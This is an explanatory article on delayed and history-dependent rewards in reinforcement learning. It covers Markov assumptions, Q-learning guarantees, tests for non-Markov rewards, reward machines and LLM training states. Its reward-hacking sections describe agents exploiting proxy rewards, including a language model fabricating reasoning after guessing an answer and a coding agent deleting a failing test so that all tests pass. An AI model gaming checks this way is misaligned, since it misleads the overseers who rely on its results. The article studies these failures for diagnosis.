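# Delayed and history-dependent rewards in reinforcement learning: failed guarantees, reward hacking and remedies

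## Background: states, rewards and the Markov assumption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. After each action, the agent's environment returns a new situation and a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, play Go and time traffic lights, and developers of large language models now use it as a stage of training. Most of its theory assumes that the expected reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. Many real rewards break this assumption. A courier earns a fee at the customer's door only after picking up the package elsewhere, and a shopkeeper may know the day's total takings but not the amount of each sale.

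The agent may then fail to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, or it may find that behaviour but have a reward that does not match what the designers wanted. These two problems can look alike to an observer.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each discrete time step $t$, the agent receives the state $S_t$, a description of the environment, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the whole environment with a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$, given action $a$ in state $s$.

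The process is Markov because that function does not depend on earlier states and actions. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. A photograph of a ball in flight is a poor state for predicting where the ball will land because it lacks the ball's velocity, but the photograph and the velocity together are enough. The same physical task can therefore be Markov or not, depending on what an engineer puts into the state.

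A Markov reward has an expected value that depends only on the current state and action. The reward can still be random. A slot machine that pays out on average once in twenty pulls gives a Markov reward as long as the odds do not depend on earlier pulls.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the rule looks at the current state and nothing else, the policy is memoryless. To compare policies one needs a measure of long-run success, and the usual one is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

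$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives on the tenth step from now is multiplied by $\gamma^9 \approx 0.39$. In tasks that end, such as games, $\gamma$ can equal 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards. With or without discounting, the return satisfies the recursion $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, on which most learning algorithms depend.

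The Q-value of an action in a state, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking that action there and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Because the return includes later rewards, an action with a negative immediate reward can have a high Q-value if it leads to large rewards later.

### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Write $q_*(s,a)$ for the highest Q-value that any policy can achieve. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

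$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S_{t+1}, a') \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

In words, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With finitely many states and actions, and $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Choosing the action with the highest $q_*$ in every state then gives an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. This policy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state, so remembering the past gives an agent no advantage in an MDP with a Markov reward.

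Solving the equation directly requires knowledge of $p$, which the designer of a learning agent seldom has. Q-learning gets round this. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action and, after each step, adjusts the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose an entry is 2.0, the step gives no reward, and the highest entry in the next state is 5.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bracket is 4.5, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the entry moves to 2.25. In this way, each update spreads value one step backwards through the table, from where reward arrives towards the actions that led there.

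Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $q_*$ with probability 1 under four conditions:

- the rewards are bounded;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number (a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try will do);
- the values sit in a look-up table.

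The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and its last condition excludes neural networks. Watkins and Dayan cite earlier work by Watkins showing that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. They add that the proof does not extend easily to updates that use rewards from several steps at once.

The task description, which precedes these conditions, includes the Markov assumption that the mean reward depends only on the state and action. The proof uses an artificial process that replays the agent's recorded experience. As the record grows, the average reward for each state and action in this process approaches the true average, and so the Q-values approach their true values. This requires each state and action to have one true average. If the reward for the same action in the same state depends on what the agent did earlier, the average shifts with the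 agent's behaviour, which changes throughout training. The theorem then no longer guarantees convergence, although a particular agent may still learn something useful.

### Four kinds of late or history-dependent reward

People use "delayed reward" for at least four situations, and the theorem covers only one of them.

**A reward at the end of the task.** For chess, Sutton and Barto give the natural reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent may play sixty moves without feedback, but the reward is still Markov because the final position and move fully determine it, provided the state records castling rights and repeated positions as well as the board. With such rewards, all the guarantees still hold, but learning is slow because the agent must work out which of many moves earned the win, a problem known as credit assignment.

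In a task with **delayed rewards**, each step earns an ordinary Markov reward, but the agent receives it $k$ steps later. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) builds such test environments from ordinary MDPs, using a wrapper that moves the reward of step $t-k$ to step $t$ and delivers any remaining rewards at the end. The reward received no longer matches the current state and action, so it is not Markov. In a task without end, the delay multiplies every policy's return by $\gamma^k$, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends, the last few rewards arrive less than $k$ steps late, so the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when $\gamma = 1$. The delay makes learning harder because a reward arrives next to an action that did not earn it.

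A reward may sum up an interval rather than a single action. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic control, where it is hard to measure how much congestion one switch of one light removed, but easy to measure the vehicles' average travel time once they have passed through. In robotics, sensors often report rewards less frequently than the controller acts. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) describes a further complication in advertising: one advertisement may bring in purchases over a long period, and the advertiser sees only the total at any moment, not how much each advertisement contributed.

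Han and colleagues note that the optimal policies need only the current state if the total reward for an interval is the sum of per-step rewards. This is not quite exact with discounting, because a reward earned just before the interval ends is delivered sooner than one earned just after, so an agent that can tell when the interval will end may gain by hurrying. If the total depends on the sequence of steps in some other way, the best policy may have to account for what has already happened in the interval.

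How late a reward comes does not determine whether it is Markov. The same paper lists molecular design as a delayed-reward task, since only the finished molecule can be scored. But if the state records the molecule built so far, the final state and action determine the score, so the reward is Markov, as in chess.

**A reward triggered by past events** need not arrive late. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, two deliveries that look identical in the state can earn different rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general form, in which the reward is a function of the whole history of states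 while the transitions stay Markov. The agent often needs the past to act well, as the robot does when its best action depends on whether an order is outstanding. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) holds that for many practical tasks the most natural choice of state leads to rewards of this kind.

| Reward | Example | Is it Markov? | Is some memoryless policy optimal? |
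|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, set by the final state and action | Win at chess | Yes | Yes |
| Paid a fixed number of steps late | Payment on account | No | Yes, apart from end effects of discounting |
| Summed up over an interval | Average travel time | No | Yes for a plain sum, apart from effects of discounting; otherwise not always |
| Triggered by past events | Coffee only if ordered | No | Often not |

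Real tasks can mix these kinds of reward. For example, a warehouse may pay a weekly bonus for orders that were both packed and checked. This bonus is an interval total of event-triggered rewards.

### Two meanings of "delayed"

In the literature, "delayed MDP" usually refers to a delay in observing the state, computing an action or the action taking effect, rather than a delay in reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*. In their account, only the total of the three delays matters for decisions. "Delayed feedback" can also refer to a delay in observing the state, which is fixed in *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026).

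Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), in *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays*, estimate that confirming a COVID-19 case could take almost 11 days from infection, so a person deciding whether to isolate had to rely on outdated information about their own health. Such a delay reduces the expected reward even of an agent that has learned perfectly. In a two-state example from the same paper, where the more likely transition has probability $p$, the best expected reward falls from $p$ to $1 - 2p(1-p)$ when information comes one step late. For $p = 0.9$, it falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

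Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) classify delays as observation, action or reward delays. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) follows this classification but sets reward delay aside because it mainly affects performance during learning. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) also concentrates on observation and action delays. Sintes et al.'s reason applies when a reward merely arrives late, but not when it depends on past events, because an agent without memory can then remain suboptimal however long it trains.

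Han and colleagues introduced the delayed-reward MDP (DRMDP) to model late rewards. In a DRMDP, the agent sees the current state immediately and its actions take effect without delay, but the reward arrives only at the end of an interval. That reward may depend on everything the agent did in the interval.

### Reward hacking and failure to learn

So far the question has been whether an agent can maximise the reward it receives, which is separate from whether that reward is the right one. Designers usually train an agent on a proxy reward that they can measure, in place of the true reward, which reflects what they actually want. Informally, reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even if doing so loses the game. The learning algorithm is working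 correctly in such a case, and a better one would only find the bad strategy sooner.

The distinction is easy to miss in practice. One of the textbook's exercises describes a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. Every route out of the maze earns exactly 1, so a robot that always escapes eventually already has the highest possible return. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the reward did not depend on speed. A reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze would give faster escapes a higher return.

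Telling the two failures apart requires both the proxy return and the true score. A proxy return that is low compared with what is achievable suggests a learning problem, while a high proxy return with a low true score suggests a problem with the reward. Both problems can occur together, and the true score is often hard to get. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that developers train on proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

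Their survey also describes a form of hacking that involves history. Developers often train language models with an automatic check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. A model that reasons its way to the answer receives the same score as one that guesses it and then makes up the reasoning. Like the chess reward, this reward is Markov because the finished answer determines it. The designers wanted sound reasoning, but that is a property of the history, which the reward leaves out. A Markov reward allows the theorems about learning to apply, but it does not ensure that the agent learns what its designers wanted.

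### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows both failures. A delivery robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Whenever the robot is at cell 1 without a parcel, it automatically picks one up, and it drops the parcel off on reaching cell 5. The designers want parcels delivered, so the true reward is 1 for each parcel brought to cell 5 and 0 for everything else.

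The robot's only sensor reports the number of the cell it is in. Suppose it is in cell 4 and moves right. If it has come from cell 1, it delivers a parcel and should earn 1. If it has just dropped a parcel at cell 5 and stepped back to cell 4, it arrives with nothing and should earn 0. The state and the action are the same in both cases. The reward depends on whether the robot has visited cell 1 since its last delivery, and the cell number does not record that.

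The delivery reward is therefore event-triggered, like the coffee order, although it arrives without delay. The transitions are Markov, since the cell number and the move determine the next cell. The robot's best strategy is to walk back and forth along the whole corridor, four moves each way, making one delivery every eight steps.

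## How to test whether a reward depends on delay or history

The corridor robot's problem is easy to see because the whole task can be described in a paragraph. In a larger task, the missing fact may be stored in a variable deep in the reward code or remembered by a human evaluator. Reading the code is the easiest way to look for it. Experiments and statistics can then address any remaining questions.

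### List everything the reward reads

An engineer can start by listing every quantity that the reward code reads, including clocks, counters, files and variables that persist between steps, and marking those missing from the agent's state. If people score the agent, the list should also include what they see and remember, since a rater who watched the whole episode may score the final step differently from one who saw only the end. In the robot example, the state lacks a flag for whether the robot holds a parcel.

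A reward that uses an item missing from the state is still Markov if the state determines the item anyway, or if the item varies at random regardless of what the agent did, like the draw inside a slot machine. The reward may depend on history if earlier states or actions can change the item, as a visit to cell 1 changes the parcel flag.

Rewards that depend on the time need separate treatment. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) distinguishes the Markov assumption from stationarity, the assumption that the probabilities of outcomes for a given state and action stay the same over time. A bonus that expires at noon violates stationarity if the state doesn't include the time of day, even though the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions. Adding the time of day to the state fixes this problem.

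For each suspect reward, it helps to work out how far back the relevant events are. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* defines a memory demand structure as a set of time steps whose observations and actions predict the next state and reward as well as the full history does. In an MDP, the current step is enough. If a reward arrives $k$ steps late, the set must also include the step $k$ back. For the robot, the set must include enough earlier steps to show which end of the corridor it visited last, and that visit can be any number of steps in the past.

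### Look for two histories that disagree

A Markov reward has one expected value for each state and action, so a single counterexample settles the matter. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in the same state, and let the agent choose the same action $a$ after each. If

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] \neq \mathbb{E}[R \mid h', a],$$

the reward is not Markov. The robot's moves right from cell 4 with and without a parcel are such a pair, and a single run of six moves contains both: starting at cell 1 with a parcel, it visits cells 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5.

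*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) calls such a pair a reward conflict and requires the next state to match as well. This prevents false alarms when, for example, a robot's wheels sometimes slip and two attempts at the same move earn different rewards because one of them failed.

When the reward is noisy, a difference between two individual rewards doesn't prove that the reward depends on history, because the definition concerns averages. Hyde and Santos suggest sampling each history repeatedly and comparing, for instance, the mean rewards. Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.6 after another. With 20 replays of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. With 100 replays of each, the standard error is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance.

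The list of suspected dependencies shows which pairs of histories to test. For a possible delay of $k$ steps, the histories should differ $k$ steps back and agree from then on. For an event such as a coffee order, only one history should include it. For a reward that may be a total over an interval, one history can start the interval well and the other badly, with the same final step in both.

Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence than finding one, since the reward may depend on an event that nobody thought to vary. Proving that the reward does not depend on delay or history requires checking its code to confirm that every item it reads is either in the state or harmless.

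### Test logged data

Hospitals and factories seldom have a simulator that can replay histories, but they often have logs. One can use the logs to predict the reward from the current state and action, then check whether adding earlier steps as inputs improves the prediction.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a formal test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. They train one model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and another to work backwards from the current step to the previous one. If the data are Markov, the two models' errors should be unrelated. The test multiplies the errors and checks whether the average product is close to zero at many lags. In theory, the average is zero for Markov data even if one of the models is wrong. The test also works on sine and cosine transforms of the variables, which lets it detect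 dependence that an ordinary correlation would miss.

The test covers rewards if the analyst adds each reward to the observation that follows it. A pass then applies to a state that includes the latest reward, and the agent may not see that reward. The theory assumes that the actions came from one fixed policy based only on the current state. Logs recorded during training violate this assumption because the policy was changing.

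When the test rejects the Markov assumption, Shi and colleagues add one more past step to the state and test again, stopping at the first state that passes. Shi describes applying this procedure to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations were blood glucose, calorie intake and exercise, the action was an insulin dose, and the reward was negative whenever glucose left the normal range. The table shows results from the more reliable of two tests and the estimated return of a policy trained on each version of the state. Small p-values are evidence against the Markov assumption, and returns closer to zero are better.

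| Hours of data in the state | p-value | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 10 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

Four hours is the shortest history that passes at the usual 5% level, and the four-hour policy also has the best estimated return. The results are strong evidence against one hour but only modest evidence for exactly four, because the returns go up and down as the history gets longer and most of the gain comes from adding the second hour.

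Sometimes no window of past steps is long enough. In a standard test problem, an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger by listening, and it hears wrongly 15% of the time. However long the window is, sounds from before it still add information. Given at least 100 recorded runs, the test of Shi and colleagues rejected windows of up to seven steps almost every time. Repeated rejection like this suggests a hidden state that calls for other methods.

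### The Markov Violation Score

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 to measure how badly the assumption fails, which a p-value does not measure. The score is calculated in two stages.

In the first, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Mysore uses 200 trees and predicts each step using only the trees that were not trained on it. Subtracting the prediction from the actual next observation leaves a residual, the part that the forest did not predict.

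In the second, two ridge regressions try to predict the residuals. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. One regression sees the current observation and action, while the other also sees the two steps before. Both train on the first 70% of the log and predict the last 30%. If their mean squared errors are $\text{MSE}_M$ and $\text{MSE}_H$, the score is

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_M - \text{MSE}_H}{\text{MSE}_M},$$

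with negative values set to 0. Errors of 0.50 without history and 0.30 with it would give 0.4. The forest comes first because a linear model may find earlier steps useful just for approximating a curved relationship, such as a pendulum's swing, that the current step fully determines.

Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of six simulated control tasks and three learning algorithms. After training, Mysore added noise to the recorded observations and carried a fraction of each step's noise over to the next. A larger fraction means a stronger dependence on the past, so the score should rise. It rose in 7 combinations, most clearly for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with 17 sensor readings, where the rank correlation reached 0.78. It fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. According to Mysore, in tasks with few readings and regular movements the forest fits the noise pattern itself,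 which leaves little for the second stage to detect. A low score in a small task therefore doesn't rule out dependence on the past.

Still, the other methods did worse. With the partial-correlation method from *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025), which detects only linear dependence, the score rose with the noise in none of the 16 combinations. With a simple linear comparison, it rose in 3.

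The test worked more cleanly on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When Mysore hid the two velocities, the score on a trained policy's log rose from 0.00 to 0.42. A policy that also saw the two previous observations then recovered the full reward of 500, compared with 43 without them. With the velocities hidden, a random policy's log scored only 0.002, so whether the test finds a violation depends heavily on which policy produced the log.

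The score has other limits. It looks back only two steps, its second stage is linear, and it has no known error rates.

### From observations to rewards

Mysore's score concerns observations, so an environment can score well even if its reward depends heavily on history. In the corridor, the score would be zero because the robot's movements do not depend on the past, even though the delivery reward does.

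To test the reward, both models predict it. If the reward depends on the next state, both models also need the next state as an input, for the same reason that Hyde and Santos require it to match. Suppose the robot has wandered left and right at random for a long time. When it moves right from cell 4, it carries a parcel one time in four, so the best prediction from the cell and the move is 0.25, with a mean squared error of 3/16. The two previous cells improve the prediction, because a robot that has just come from cell 5 is certainly empty, while one that came through cells 2 and 3 probably has a parcel. The best predictor that also uses those two cells halves the error, for a score of 0.5. A linear second stage would score lower, because where the robot was before matters only in combination with where it is now.

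Now suppose the log comes from a robot that has already learned to walk the whole corridor back and forth. Every move right from cell 4 then delivers a parcel, so the cell and the move predict the reward perfectly and the test detects no problem. In CartPole, the test detected the problem with the trained policy but not with the random one. Here the reverse is true, so a log for this test should contain both practised and exploratory behaviour.

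Rewards are also often rare. In 1,000 random steps the robot makes about 25 deliveries, and only 7 or 8 of them would fall in the last 30% of the log. The window also has to reach back far enough, since a window of two earlier steps is too short to detect a reward that arrives ten steps late. Adding earlier steps one at a time gives a hint about the kind of dependence. If nearly all the improvement comes from one lag, the reward is probably just late, but if it accumulates over many lags, the reward more likely depends on a running total or a past event.

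Some rewards cannot be predicted from any short window of steps. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies tasks in which a hidden automaton reads a string of symbols and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. In one task, the string must contain an even number of 1s. If the symbols are random, knowing the last three does not help predict whether the total is even, and neither does knowing any other incomplete selection. Allchin trained networks to predict the hidden state directly. A recurrent network that read the whole string was always right, even on strings four times as long as those in training, while a network with a fixed window did no better than chance on the longer strings. A test of lagged steps would give this reward a score near zero, even though the reward depends on every symbol in the string.

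### Infer the hidden trigger from reward traces

After a test detects history dependence, the engineer still has to find out which events matter. Learning a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks those events, can identify them. Most methods for learning one require a list of candidate events in advance. Hyde and Santos learn one without such a list, using traces, which are records of states, actions and rewards.

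The search starts with a machine that has two memory states. A solver assigns every step of every trace to a transition between memory states, following three rules: every trace starts in the same memory state, each later step starts in the memory state where the previous one ended, and the same step in the same memory state always has the same outcome and reward. Of the assignments that follow these rules, the solver picks the one with the fewest triggers, which are steps that change the memory state. If no assignment follows the rules, the solver adds a memory state and tries again.

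Two memory states and one trigger are enough to explain the rewards in the robot's six-move run. The trigger is an arrival at cell 5, after which the next arrival there earns no reward. Deliveries earn reward again after a trip back to cell 1, but the solver cannot find that rule until the log contains such a trip. Hyde and Santos had a similar problem with a task that required both coffee and mail. Their agent sometimes settled on one order of fetching them, and the inferred machine then had too few memory states. To gather varied traces, they let a Q-learning agent act on the current machine and report any trace that contradicts it.

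On four office tasks, the solver needed only about 4, 8, 39 and 44 contradictory traces, but the total solving time rose from 0.1 seconds to about 12,000 seconds. Delaying rewards made tasks much harder to solve. In a task about cooking and eating breakfast, the method took about 6 traces and 4 seconds when each step gave its own reward, but about 22 traces and 1,100 seconds when the same rewards arrived as one sum at the end. A harder version took 154 seconds with separate rewards, but with a single sum the solver found no stable answer in more than 27 hours.

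The method needs discrete states and actions, and rewards without noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* explains that an ordinary reward machine can't encode noisy rewards because it outputs a fixed number for each transition. The experiments also assumed that the machine never returns to a memory state it has left, so a robot that makes many deliveries could need new memory states for every trip. When the method works, the machine identifies what triggers the reward and can serve as the memory the agent lacks.

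### What counts as the state of a language model

Reinforcement learning on language models usually treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action appends one more. The reward is typically zero until the sequence ends. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes the final reward as a function of the finished token sequence alone.

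Such a reward is Markov because different transcripts are different states, so the same state never needs two different rewards. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object in *RL in Name Only?* that this makes the decision process degenerate, because each state already contains every action that led to it. Generating an answer, they argue, then amounts to a single choice among all possible answers.

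The whole transcript can also be a poor state to learn from. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained small networks to open a lock that requires ten correct actions in a row and resets after any mistake. A network given the current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

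When a reward is tested, the state has to be the full context on which the model bases its next token, as *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) defines it. A developer's complete log does not count as the state if the model received only part of it. The difference matters in long tasks, because developers often cut the context to a fixed length. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two less drastic methods for software agents: hiding old tool outputs while keeping the agent's reasoning and actions, and having a model summarise earlier turns. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summarising part of training. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from that summary and the last few steps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary is then the agent's only record of the steps it replaces, and that the next summary builds on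 it.

Two different histories can lead to the same state. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in one run, and in another deletes the test that exposed it. If the summary of each run records only that all tests pass, and the recent steps match, the agent continues from identical contexts. A grader that runs the original tests will reward only the first run.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) treats the full history as "sufficient by construction" and accepts a shorter state if the same agent still succeeds about as often. The paper's programs for updating the state cut the model's average input by up to 71% on a set of household tasks and 57% on a set of science tasks. Across both sets, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3). This is good evidence that a fixed agent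 can do without much of its transcript, but it does not show that the reward is Markov. The grader's score may still depend on a dropped fact that this agent never used, and further training could lead the agent to use it.

Rewards that depend on something outside the context also need checking. Hidden unit tests are not a problem by themselves if a given prompt always comes with the same tests, and neither are files if the prompt and the visible commands determine their contents, although the model may struggle to work those contents out. Yuan and Xie note that a typical coding agent sees its history of proposed changes but not a snapshot of the resulting code. The reward stops being Markov when the files or their test results depend on earlier actions that the context no longer shows. Leftovers from a previous attempt in a shared workspace have a similar effect. To check, an engineer can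 collect runs that reached the same context by different routes, restore each run's files, apply the same final action and compare the grades, repeating the comparison if the tests are flaky.

Other sampled answers enter through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into

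$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ holds the rewards of the whole group. Take groups of eight in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A correct answer scores about 2.65 if it is the only one, and about 0.38 if six others are also correct. The checker's reward is still Markov, but the number that drives the update depends on answers that the model did not see while writing this one, and its average shifts as the model improves. If a judge instead pays only the best answer in each group, that dependence is in the reward itself. Adding earlier steps to the context would not remove it, so a log for testing such a reward has to keep the whole group together.

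## What standard algorithms learn when the reward is not Markov

A standard algorithm can still be trained on a reward that depends on history. Some agents learn well, but others settle on a poor policy and stay there however long they train, even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. Han and colleagues used their delayed-reward MDP to work out several such failures on tasks small enough to solve by hand.

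### The delayed-reward MDP

The transitions in a DRMDP are Markov, and an independent random draw sets the length $n_i$ of the $i$th interval. Write $t_i$ for the interval's first step and $\tau_i$ for the sequence of states and actions inside it. The interval's expected reward, $r(\tau_i)$, can be any function of that sequence. Since it arrives on the interval's last step, the return, counting steps from 0, is

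$$R = \sum_i \gamma^{\,t_{i+1}-1}\, r(\tau_i).$$

Han and colleagues compare two kinds of policy. One uses only the current state and the number of steps since the current interval began, and the other uses every state and action since then. They prove that some policy of the second kind is always optimal, because nothing before the current interval affects future transitions or rewards. In some problems, no policy of the first kind is optimal.

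In a wider version of the model, the reward also depends on the last $c$ steps before the interval, so the agent has to remember those steps as well. Even this version does not fit the corridor robot. The robot can earn a reward at any step, so each interval is a single step, but its last visit to cell 1 may have been any number of steps earlier. Ending an interval at each delivery would not help, because the robot's moves would then determine the interval's length, which in a DRMDP is independent of the agent's actions.

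### A task that needs memory

In the simplest example, the agent starts in state $A_0$ or $A_1$ with equal probability. Both lead to state $B$, where the agent chooses 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the choice differs from the starting state's number and 0 if it matches, a rule known as exclusive-or.

A memoryless policy chooses 1 at $B$ with some fixed probability $q$. It succeeds with probability $q$ after $A_0$ and $1-q$ after $A_1$, so its average reward is

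$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. An agent that remembers where it started earns 1 every time. A step count makes no difference because $B$ always comes second.

Tabular Q-learning converges to the same value for both actions at $B$, because each succeeds half the time. These averages are accurate, but they don't help the agent choose between the actions. More data or a larger network cannot fix this if the state is the only input.

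Han and colleagues looked for a condition under which the agent can do without this memory. Split an interval into an earlier part, $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_2$, and a later part, $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$. The reward is past-invariant if the earlier part never changes which later part pays more:

$$r(\sigma_1\rho_1) > r(\sigma_1\rho_2) \iff r(\sigma_2\rho_1) > r(\sigma_2\rho_2).$$

A plain sum of per-step rewards meets this condition, but the exclusive-or reward does not, because choosing 1 yields more reward after $A_0$ and less after $A_1$.

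Past-invariance is too weak to guarantee that a memoryless policy is optimal. In another of their examples, the agent first receives a number, 10 or 0.1 with equal probability, and then picks $+1$ or $-1$. The reward for this interval is the product of the two. Picking $+1$ ends the task, while picking $-1$ leads to a second interval with a reward of 5. Ignoring discounting, an agent with 10 should pick $+1$, for a total of 10 rather than $-5$. An agent with 0.1 should pick $-1$, for a total of 4.9 rather than 0.1. An agent that remembers its number therefore averages 7.45, while the best memoryless policy, which always picks $+1$, averages 5.05. The reward is past-invariant because $+1$ always gives the higher reward within the first interval. But the best choice also depends on whether that advantage, 20 or 0.2, exceeds the 5 available later.

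A stronger condition requires the size of the gap to stay the same as well:

$$r(\sigma_1\rho_1) - r(\sigma_1\rho_2) = r(\sigma_2\rho_1) - r(\sigma_2\rho_2).$$

Under this condition, some optimal policy uses only the state and the step count. The condition holds for plain sums and for sums weighted by each step's position. Han and colleagues' proof that their repaired algorithm never makes a policy worse also needs this stronger condition. The proof assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on what came earlier in the interval, which is false in the example with 10 and 0.1.

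Han and colleagues call such cases "bizarre" and expect most real rewards to avoid them. That may be optimistic, because contests that count only the best attempt are common, and their reward fails the stronger condition. In such a contest, a competitor who already has a good score can take risks that a competitor with no score should avoid.

### Fixed-point bias

Q-learning can also fail when the agent needs no memory. In Han and colleagues' next example, every interval lasts two steps and the agent starts at $A$ or $B$ with equal probability. At $A$ it chooses between $a_0$, which earns 0.01 and leads to $C$, and $a_1$, which earns 1 and leads to $D$. At $B$ it has one action, which earns $-1$ and also leads to $D$. The second step earns nothing, but the agent receives the interval's total reward at that step. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses $a_1$ at $A$.

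| Route | Probability | Reward received on the second step |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $C$ | $(1-p)/2$ | 0.01 |
| $A$, then $D$ | $p/2$ | 1 |
| $B$, then $D$ | $1/2$ | $-1$ |

The best policy always chooses $a_1$. Its gain of 1 from $A$ cancels the unavoidable loss of 1 from $B$, so its value is 0.

Now evaluate the actions as Q-learning does, by adding the reward on the current step to the discounted value of the next state. State $C$ always pays 0.01, so $a_0$ is worth $0.01\gamma$. State $D$ pays 1 or $-1$ depending on the route, and its value is the average over visits:

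$$Q(D) = \frac{\frac{p}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac12 \cdot(-1)}{\frac{p}{2}+\frac12} = \frac{p-1}{p+1}.$$

Han and colleagues give this value as $(p-1)/2$, which omits the division by the probability of reaching $D$. Both formulas lead to the same conclusion. The value of $D$ is never above 0, so $a_1$, worth $\gamma(p-1)/(p+1)$, always looks worse than $a_0$.

Suppose the agent starts with the optimal policy, $p = 1$. It estimates 0 for $a_1$ and $0.01\gamma$ for $a_0$, so it switches to $a_0$. The new policy has value $\frac12(0.01\gamma) - \frac12\gamma = -0.495\gamma$. As $p$ falls, the estimate for $a_1$ drops towards $-\gamma$, so the agent has even less reason to switch back. Han and colleagues call this fixed-point bias because the updates converge to the wrong values.

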